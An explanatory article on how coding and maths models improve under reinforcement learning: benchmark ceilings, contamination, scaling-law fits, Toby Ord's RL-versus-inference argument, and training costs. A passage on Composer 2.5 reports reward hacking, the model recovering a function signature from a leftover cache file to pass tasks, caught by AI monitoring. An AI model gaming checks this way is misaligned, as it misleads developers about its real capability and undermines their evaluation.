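SWE-bench Verified has an effective ceiling of about 84%, so it now barely separates strong models. In the scores that Microsoft AI collected from other developers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 all fall between 79.6% and 80.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same four range from 59.1% to 67.9%. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a similar example, in which Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two are further apart on broader tests.

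Contamination is a separate problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the public fixes from memory, probably because they had seen them during pre-training.

Contamination could affect the curve from a single RL run, even though every checkpoint has the same pre-training. RL rewards whatever passes the tests, so it could make a model better at recalling a fix that it only half remembers, and that improvement would look just like better programming. A model that remembers the original fix can also pass a faulty test that requires a detail the issue never mentions, which an independent solution will usually fail. A score well above 84% could therefore be a sign of contamination rather than exceptional skill.

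Keeping the RL tasks separate from the benchmark only partly prevents contamination. Du and colleagues made sure that none of their training repositories appears in SWE-bench Verified, but they didn't control what Qwen had seen before. Newer tasks are a better check. The 72-billion-parameter agent that scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified scored 35% and 31% on two recent sets from SWE-rebench, which its maintainers keep updating. We would expect contamination to cause such a drop, but the newer tasks may also be harder.

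Many developers have moved to SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety added the benchmark to its public dashboard for the same reason. The public part covers four programming languages instead of Python alone. Scores have risen so fast that the benchmark may not stay useful for long.

### A large compute increase on one base model

Cognition's results for SWE-1.6 come closer than most company results to isolating the effect of RL. Cognition started from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, improved the RL recipe and expanded its infrastructure to allow about a hundred times as much compute. It also checked that no repository appeared in both the training tasks and SWE-Bench Pro. In March 2026, with training still under way, the score on that benchmark had risen from 40.1% to 51.7%, according to Aigazine.

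If the preview used the full hundredfold increase in compute, the gain was 5.8 points per tenfold increase. The odds of solving a task rose by a factor of only 1.6. The return on compute could be higher, because the run wasn't finished and may have used less than a hundred times as much, or lower, because the better recipe and larger set of environments probably helped. Two points can't show whether the curve bends, although Baronio and colleagues say the model continued to improve with more steps.

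SWE-1.6 also thinks for longer and takes more turns than SWE-1.5, especially on hard problems. Cognition's staff found that it sometimes looped or checked its work excessively. Such behaviour may still raise scores on a benchmark that grades only the final code, while making the agent slower and more annoying to use.

The choice of base model can greatly affect how quickly scores rise. Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* reports that a coding agent built on Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, needed 50 steps and less than a day to match what a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. The larger model looks far better when scores are plotted against steps or days, but it probably uses much more compute per token, so its advantage in FLOP could be small or nonexistent.

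### Cursor's curves on held-out tasks

Cursor reports a comparable increase for Composer 1.5, released in February 2026. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, the company started from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 and used 20 times as much RL. Post-training took more compute than pre-training. Scores on Cursor's internal benchmark kept rising with more RL, most clearly on hard tasks.

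Composer 2 has a different base model, Kimi K2.5, which Cursor trained further on code before RL. Its average score and best-of-k score (the best of k attempts) rose throughout RL on held-out tasks and on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers.

The design avoids some of the problems with other curves. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, so the model could not memorise answers by repetition. CursorBench isn't public, which makes contamination much less likely. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Its task descriptions are also much shorter, so the agent has to work out more for itself.

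Cursor argues that the rise in best-of-k shows that RL adds new ways to solve problems as well as making the model more consistent. Meta drew the same inference from pass@16. Both inferences are open to the objection that a rare success can become common without the model learning a new approach. However, the curves are evidence against the stronger worry that RL improves the average by narrowing the range of problems a model can solve.

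The rising scores are less informative about the return on a fixed set of tasks. In the later stages, Cursor selected harder training problems more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of thinking required. That probably helped keep the scores rising. Composer 2's final score of 61.3% on CursorBench is 37% higher than Composer 1.5's in relative terms, but the two models have different bases, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

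Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. During training, it began to solve most of the problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run continued. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with the original tests providing the reward.

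The new tasks also gave the model new ways to cheat. In one case, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a function it was supposed to write from scratch. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find such cases.

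## What raises the ceiling

A training run can level off while coding models as a whole keep improving, because developers keep changing the model, the recipe and the problems, which together determine the fitted ceiling. Most experiments that change one of these at a time use mathematics problems, and one uses chess. Only a few use code, and those rarely estimate a ceiling.

### A slow start and a higher finish

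Khatri and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with two limits on answer length, about 14,000 tokens and about 32,000. With the shorter limit, the fitted ceiling is 0.610 and the midpoint (where the model has made half of its total gain) comes at 2,542 GPU-hours. With the longer limit, the ceiling is 0.645 and the midpoint comes at 11,272. The exponents are nearly equal, at 1.92 and 1.89. Here are both curves, drawn from an assumed starting pass rate of 40%:

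| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Shorter limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50.3% | 41.3% |
| 5,000 | 56.5% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 50.9% |
| 20,000 | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| 40,000 | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| 80,000 | 61.0% | 63.9% |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the shorter limit is ahead by almost nine points. The curves cross at around 28,000 GPU-hours, though this estimate moves from 24,000 to 35,000 as the assumed starting score drops from 45% to 30%. The run with the shorter limit gains one point between 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours and less than half a point over the next two doublings. Someone who saw only that run might decide that RL had stopped helping, even though the same model would still be improving on the same problems under the longer limit.

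The longer limit probably slows early progress because each rollout can use more compute, which leaves fewer updates per GPU-hour. It also lets the model use more test-time compute on the validation problems, so some of the higher final performance may come from that rather than from better training.

### Repairs to the recipe

One of the biggest changes in the ScaleRL study came from numerical precision. As in Microsoft AI's run, the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when the parameters are identical. The algorithm compares them through a ratio:

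ratio = probability in the training software / probability in the generating software

The ratio is meant to measure how far the model has moved since it wrote the attempt. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, and a popular variant called DAPO both ignore a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. One DAPO recipe in the study sets the upper limit at 1.26. If the generating software gives a token in a passing rollout a probability of 1.0% and the training software gives it 1.3%, the ratio is 1.3. This exceeds the limit, so the token contributes nothing, even though the model may not have changed.

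The mismatch is worst in the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When Khatri and colleagues computed that layer in 32-bit precision in both pieces of software, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

But when the researchers removed this fix from the ScaleRL recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling barely changed. This is probably because ScaleRL uses a different loss function, CISPO, which caps large ratios instead of discarding the tokens, so a rounding error changes how much a token counts but doesn't remove it from the update. This fits the researchers' explanation that the fix helps GRPO and DAPO most by reducing numerical instability. The fix still improved results on the larger Scout model with the full recipe, so it can be worth keeping even if it makes little difference on another model.

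The fitted ceiling also rose when CISPO, dropping groups that carry no learning signal, or dropping problems the model had already mastered was added to the baseline on its own. Taking any one of these choices out of the full recipe moved the ceiling by no more than the study's two-point error margin, and mostly changed how quickly performance rose with compute. The exponent was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss, so going from half of the total gain to 90% of it takes 3.0 times as much compute with CISPO and 3.5 times as much with DAPO's loss.

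Khatri and colleagues also list choices that mainly affect speed: how to average the loss across rollouts, how to normalise advantages, and whether to penalise long answers. They are less consistent about whether the ceiling depends on how closely generation and training overlap. In the main text they report similar ceilings for the two designs they compared, but in an appendix they list this among the few choices that shift the ceiling. In the 16,000-hour test, going back to the older design left the ceiling within the margin, so the evidence better supports an effect on speed.

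The 16,000 GPU-hour tests deserve more weight than the tests of single additions, which were much shorter. Instability limited the baseline to about 3,500 GPU-hours and the run with the precision fix to about 6,000, so their fits, which start at the usual 1,500-hour cutoff, cover only a 2.3-fold and a fourfold range of compute. The exact ceilings are therefore uncertain, but it is clear enough that a faulty recipe keeps a model below the level it could reach, and that once the main faults are fixed, further tuning mostly saves compute.

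### Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model

Changes to the scale of training moved the ceiling even with the full recipe in place. The last column applies the sigmoid formula to each fit:

| Mathematics run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 rollouts per step, 14,000-token limit | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 2,818 | 9,800 |
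| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| 32,000-token limit | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, and each run needed four to five times as much compute to get close to its ceiling. The gain is only a little larger than the error margin. In the same study, halving the attempts per problem to eight while keeping the total batch fixed gave a ceiling of 0.585, 2.5 points below the standard run, but Khatri and colleagues describe those curves as essentially unchanged. The batch-size result is firmer than the answer-length result because the 100,000 GPU-hour run used the larger batch and levelled off near 0.65.

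Scout raised the ceiling by ten points. It uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train Scout. The two models also differ in architecture and pre-training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

All of these ceilings are for mathematics. The study's only ceiling for code, 0.615, comes from the joint run, and there is no second coding run to show how longer answers, a larger batch or a larger model would change it.

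### Model size and pre-training

A cleaner test of size uses models from one family. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the failure rate, 1 − R, with a power law:

log(1 − R) = −k × log(C) + E

Here k is the learning efficiency and E is a constant for each model. If k were 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth, for example from 60% to 48%. The efficiency depends on the number of parameters, N:

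k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N₀ is the model size at which efficiency, k, reaches half of its maximum, K_max. Doubling the size from there raises k to 67% of the maximum, and doubling it again raises k to 80%. In the experiments, the improvement from extra size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

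The "saturation" that Tan and colleagues describe is a limit on how fast large models learn, and it doesn't measure where their performance levels off. Their formula has no ceiling below 100%, so fitting it could not have revealed one. Model size also didn't fully determine performance. The largest Qwen model reached about 59% on held-out problems, while a Llama model of nearly the same size peaked at about 50%.

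These gains barely carried over to code, with only a marginal improvement on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. But the mathematics-only run on Qwen3-14B-Base gained about six points on LiveCodeBench, so a higher mathematics ceiling may or may not raise coding scores.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues used chess to isolate the effect of pre-training. They pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. Using chess let them repeat the whole process dozens of times, which would be far too expensive with large language models.

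The most direct evidence that pre-training raises the ceiling comes from ten versions of a 20-million-parameter model that differed in how much pre-training they had received. With the same RL recipe and the same puzzles, their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, an almost fourfold difference due to pre-training alone. A linear fit on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next move in games it hasn't seen, accounted for 90% of the variation. Finding the ceilings of the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

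Across 36 runs on four sizes of model, the researchers instead predicted the score at a given amount of RL compute:

score = f(pre-training loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

T is the number of pre-training tokens and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term sets the level and the second sets the slope. Models with lower loss scored higher after RL, and models that had seen more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, at least until the puzzles became too easy for them. The law was less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it. When Shen and colleagues held out the 680-million-parameter model, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they held out one of the smaller sizes.

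Pre-training mattered even more for pass@16. For the larger chess models, RL left this measure nearly flat, while extra pre-training raised it. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred, which partly cancelled the benefit.

The team repeated the experiment on mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter language model, starting RL from 14 checkpoints pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They found the same relationships, which makes it less likely that these are specific to chess.

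### More attempts at each problem

A developer with a fixed budget of rollouts can make more attempts at each problem or take more training steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this trade-off on mathematics with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They counted compute in rollouts:

C = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

A run with a budget of about a million rollouts and 32 problems per step has 4,096 steps with eight attempts per problem, but only 64 steps with 512 attempts.

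Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more attempts started slowly but kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts therefore grew with the compute budget, up to a point. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts remained best at the largest budgets, even though the researchers tried up to 2,048. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off at a lower value, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that gave the model little or nothing to learn from.

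Extra attempts seem to help partly by reducing interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. After training with eight attempts per problem, the model almost never solved some problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time before RL. With more attempts, progress was more even across problems. The main benefits were greater reliability on the easier set and solutions to previously missed problems on the harder set.

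More attempts can't add information that the problems don't contain. When the researchers cut the easier training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts per problem fell from 512 to 256, and using 512 led to overfitting. In a different test, however, Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training constant and found that reusing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but reusing it 100 times did.

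ScaleRL's curves hardly changed between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with *IsoCompute Playbook*. ScaleRL tested a much narrower range and kept the total batch fixed, so increasing attempts also reduced the number of problems per step.

### When the problems become too easy

A fixed set of problems can also impose a ceiling simply because the model has learned most of what they can teach. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly the learning signal disappears. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance that the group contains both passes and failures, and so gives a signal, is

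1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a model that is getting better at a problem, the formula gives:

| Pass rate on the problem | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

More attempts per problem recover some of the signal, but at a pass rate of 99%, going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times as much compute and still leaves more than half of the groups with no signal. The remaining signal is also weak. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows that the size of the update scales with √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so updates at 99% are a fifth as large as at 50%.

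The usual remedy is to supply harder problems as the model improves. *RLVE* (2025) tested this with 256 environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. One model received problems whose difficulty rose with its ability, while another drew from a fixed range that included every difficulty the first had seen. The second model consistently did worse, because only a small fraction of its problems suited it at any given time and most of its compute went to the rest.

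Problems can also be too hard. In IsoCompute, a model trained only on problems it had initially failed in all 128 attempts became much worse at easier ones. Using easier problems for half of the training set largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard problems.

### Tests on coding tasks

The coding evidence supports two of these ideas, better base models and more varied problems. For base models, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a small version of the chess experiment. Cursor gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, three different amounts of further pre-training on code, then briefly fine-tuned each version and put it through an identical RL run. The versions that were better at predicting the text of Cursor's own codebase earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

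The result is useful because it comes from a coding agent trained with the same RL recipe each time. But it has only three data points, and a higher reward at a fixed step could reflect a higher start, a faster climb or a higher ceiling. The chess results suggest it could be all three.

For problems, the most detailed evidence comes from He and colleagues, who separated three ways of adding data for agents. A developer can add tasks, add environments for the agent to work in, or make more attempts at existing tasks. The team varied each over a 32-fold range while holding the other two fixed, and fitted this law:

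−ln(success rate) = L∞ + K_E / E^a + K_T / T^b + K_n / n^c + interaction

E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks and n the number of attempts at each task in each environment. The K terms are constants, and the interaction term allows environments and tasks to affect each other's value. L∞ is what remains with unlimited data, so a given model's success rate has a ceiling of e^(−L∞). If L∞ were 0.3, for instance, the ceiling would be 74%.

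For an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, the exponents were 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments reduces the environment term by about 24%, doubling tasks reduces the task term by 15%, and doubling attempts reduces the attempt term by 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. He and colleagues defend the order but not the exact values, which shift between settings.

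Training on more codebases mattered most. In one comparison on software tasks, researchers replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories, keeping the number of environments and the compute the same. Success on repositories the agent had never seen rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. This is the clearest coding result in which changing the problems raised the score without extra compute. It doesn't measure a ceiling directly, but an agent trained on only one repository would have looked much closer to its limit than it was.

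The study tested its full law on a category called "math+code", but this consists of mathematics problems that the model solves with a Python tool, so the results are less relevant to code than they appear. With the same budget, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with the recommended mix of data and 42.9% when nearly all the budget went to extra attempts. On software tasks, the recommended budgets for environments and tasks grow at almost the same rate. The team estimates that new repositories stop being the best purchase above roughly $40 each, and one with working tests could well cost more to prepare.

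*CodeMidas* (2026) reports training an agent on new coding environments built from existing source code. The agent's success rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the project's own validation tasks, it rose from 35.0% to 44.7%, but most of that gain came by step 40, and later checkpoints stayed roughly 8 to 10 points above the starting score. The agent's rollouts also grew longer during training, so part of the improvement came with more compute per task.

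## What the next gain costs, and how much comes from longer thinking

Coding agents trained with RL often write longer answers, so a higher score can also mean a higher cost per task. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that more RL compute does little by itself to improve performance, and that companies had found it cheap to increase only because they started with so little. He attributed most of the benefit to letting the model think for longer.

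### From two charts to a factor of 10,000

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts for the AIME mathematics exam. Increasing test-time compute a hundredfold raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

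In a later version of the argument, Ord reproduces the charts with relative compute labels, which confirm that both cover about a hundredfold range. The longer chart from the o3 launch also fits, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold.

By the same rule, ten times the RL compute should help about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer (the square root of ten is 3.2). Ord checks this against finished models. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The SWE-bench comparison is the only coding evidence in the argument. It fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord inferred that figure, so the comparison can't independently confirm the rule.

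Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match one of the old jumps between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates, one of them from a study of board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute, the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000 because it combines two rough conversions. If RL needed only one and a half times as many factors of ten, the figure would be about 30,000.

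### The rule as an exponent

The sigmoid formula turns Ord's rule into a compute exponent. Assume that the pass rate starts from a floor of 0 and has a ceiling of 100%. The odds of success are 0.25 at 20% and 4 at 80%, a 16-fold rise, so

B = log₁₀(16) / log₁₀(10,000) = 1.2 / 4 ≈ 0.30

The same rise requires a 100-fold increase in test-time compute, which gives an exponent of 0.60. With an exponent B of 0.30, each tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds of success and adds about 120 points on a rating scale. The o1 training chart alone also gives 0.30, and the o3 chart gives 0.33.

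These values are far below the ScaleRL exponents of 1.09 for code and 2.05 for mathematics, but they measure different things. A ScaleRL exponent describes how quickly one run rises from its own starting score to its own fitted ceiling. The 8-billion-parameter model with the shorter answer limit, for example, has a fitted exponent of 1.92. If it started at 40%, its curve rises from 50.3% at 2,500 GPU-hours to 60.6% at 20,000. Measured with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% instead, the same rise gives an exponent of only 0.20, because the odds of success increase 1.5-fold while compute increases eightfold.

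The choice of floor and ceiling also affects the exponent for OpenAI's data. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 95%, the o3 chart would give 0.42 instead of 0.33. OpenAI's points also come from two models and span a 10,000-fold range, while a ScaleRL fit describes one model on problems like those it trained on. Several steep curves, each starting where the last levelled off, could combine into one long, shallow curve.

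Longer answers may explain part of the shallow slope. If the average answer lengthens in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the log of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against the log of compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, but OpenAI has not published the equivalent data for o1.

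Ord links the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each rollout, and estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. A constant difference in efficiency could explain why RL needs so much compute overall, but it would only shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. The curve would become shallower only if the difference grew during training, as it would if answers kept getting longer while the reward remained a single number.

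### Splitting the gain

Separate evidence supports the claim that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its base model. Ord draws a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, then measures how far the base model falls below it. That gap is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

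| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning model's answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the base model's on MATH, and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the same models attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer thinking. It counted the gain with reasoning switched off as the contribution of RL. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the model wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's, so some of that gain also came from extra tokens. Comparing the models at equal output length is the better method.

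RL taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the gain from longer answers is also a result of RL. The percentages show how much of the gain a user has to pay for with every answer, rather than how much RL caused. They also cover only the step from an ordinary model to a first reasoning model, and none of the three benchmarks tests coding. Ord notes that it matters more how the gain from another tenfold increase in RL would divide, which outsiders can't work out from released models because those differ in other ways too.

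### The replies

Epoch AI gives the most detailed reply in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts much of the argument, including that extra test-time compute often seems the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the extra cost of answers will last.

On the first, it objects that Ord reads slopes off a few points on charts of one exam, and that better recipes can change the slope. In the ScaleRL study's comparison, the full recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's method. Doubling the exponent from 0.30 to 0.60 would cut Ord's headline number, the increase in compute needed to go from 20% to 80%, from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for test-time compute.

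That doesn't mean a doubling is likely. The ScaleRL runs used far less compute than o1 or o3, and part of the recipe's advantage came from fixing faults that limit simpler recipes. A company that had already fixed those faults would gain less. Epoch AI's other reason for expecting improvement seems stronger. RL was a small part of the total cost when OpenAI trained o1 and o3, so the company had little incentive to make it efficient.

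Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Companies can cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI cautions that models trained by imitation do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

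Falling prices help people who are satisfied with last year's ability more than people who always want the best available model on the hardest tasks, and Ord has the second group in mind.

Another objection is that longer thinking can't always substitute for training. Epoch AI points out that RL lets a model do some tasks it previously could not do with any amount of test-time compute. In the informatics olympiad, for example, o3 scored higher with 50 submissions per problem than o1-ioi did with 10,000. An exchange rate between training and test-time compute only makes sense for tasks that can be solved by adding either one. But Epoch AI concedes part of Ord's case, because RL makes many of the previously impossible tasks possible by teaching the model to use longer outputs.

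Ord's later position is milder than the original essay, which ended by saying that RL was nearing its effective limit. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public discussion held in February 2026, Ord said that adding compute would remain important but might contribute about half as much to AI progress as before. Ord expected companies to keep scaling every form of compute, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 between pre-training, RL and test-time compute. Ord also allowed for engineering improvements, which is close to Epoch AI's point about recipes, and expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later.

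### Coding at a fixed answer length

To test Ord's claim on code, researchers would train a model with increasing amounts of RL and measure its score at the same answer length each time. Published coding studies come close in different ways, but none does exactly this.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trains coding models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with answers limited to about 4,000 tokens, then tests them at limits of 4,000 and 8,000. Its modified version of GRPO beat the standard one at both limits, so the advantage did not depend on raising the limit after training. The advantage was larger at 8,000 tokens, where it reached 3.6% on LiveCodeBench for the smaller model. The experiment fixed only the maximum length, and answers still grew longer during training.

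*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable design, training models with different length penalties and plotting accuracy against average output length. However, that plot covers mathematics, and the study's coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP+, are short programming exercises.

The best indirect evidence comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on two large agent models, Pro and Flash. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts. These totaled 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, so the average rollout stayed between roughly 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. During RL, Pro's score on the DeepSWE coding benchmark rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%.

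Pro's odds of success rose 1.9-fold. If its rollouts lengthened by the whole of that range, 37%, and longer answers helped as much as they do on the AIME (an exponent of 0.60), the extra length would multiply the odds by 1.37^0.60, or about 1.2. That is about 30% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a rough check, because the averages cover all the training tasks rather than DeepSWE alone and the AIME exponent may not suit coding agents. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from something other than longer answers.

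In the open LEGO-RL run with the OpenHands scaffold, by contrast, longer responses could account for the whole gain. The average response roughly doubled in length, which by the same calculation would have multiplied the odds of success on SWE-bench Verified by about 1.6. The odds actually rose by a factor of at most about 1.3.

The reward may be one reason for the difference. Xiaomi uses extra compute on a grader that compares the solutions in a group, including those that pass the tests, and steers the model towards shorter ones. How much of the gain comes from longer thinking may depend heavily on whether training discourages unnecessary length.

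A developer can also allow longer reasoning by weakening the penalty on length. DeepSeek (2025) did this when training Speciale, a variant of its V3.2 model, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 informatics olympiad. DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added a dataset of mathematical proofs, so the result doesn't show how much the extra length contributed.

### The price of another tenfold

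RL was cheap at first because it added so little to the total cost of training. Suppose pre-training costs one unit. The third column shows how much the total training cost grows when a developer multiplies RL tenfold:

| RL cost before | RL cost after | Growth in total training cost | Deployment spending needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times | 0.45 |
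| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times | 45 |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3, in which a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total cost of training by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a million-fold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by hundreds of thousands.

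The last column accounts for the fact that a model reuses what it learned in every later answer. By Ord's rule, making every answer three times as long gives the same gain as ten times more RL, and adds twice the original cost of running the model. More RL is therefore cheaper if the original deployment spending, over the model's lifetime, is more than half the extra RL cost. In the first row, almost any commercial model meets that condition. In the third, the company would have to spend 4.5 times the cost of pre-training on deployment, which only a very widely used model could justify. If RL also lengthens the answers, the threshold is higher.

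So RL may still be worthwhile after it stops being cheap. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, which makes even a large one-off training cost attractive.

Xiaomi reports that RL cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Each point gained on DeepSWE cost an average of about $180,000 for Pro and $53,000 for Flash, though the RL also covered other kinds of work, such as visual tasks and cybersecurity.

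The next point would probably cost far more than the average point. If Xiaomi multiplied Pro's RL budget tenfold, to $26 million, and the odds of success doubled as they did on OpenAI's mathematics charts, the score would rise from 72.6% to about 84%, at roughly $2 million per point. Nobody has tested whether a tenfold increase doubles the odds on DeepSWE, and a better recipe or harder tasks could change the price considerably.

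### How large RL has become

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that this change in costs would soon slow the growth of RL compute. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months. A company can keep making such jumps by moving compute from other uses while RL is a small share of its training budget. Once RL takes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

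How soon RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs depends on how far below them it starts. Growing tenfold every four months, RL compute would increase 1,000-fold in a year, while the largest runs would grow fourfold, so the gap would shrink by a factor of 250 a year. RL would catch up in about five months if it started ten times smaller, and in about 15 months if it started a thousand times smaller. Epoch AI thought the gap was probably less than a thousandfold and that RL's growth could slow within a year or so.

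Little evidence was available. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. Both models were first trained to imitate other models' reasoning, so they needed less RL than a model without such examples would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company's spending on RL was still small, but that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

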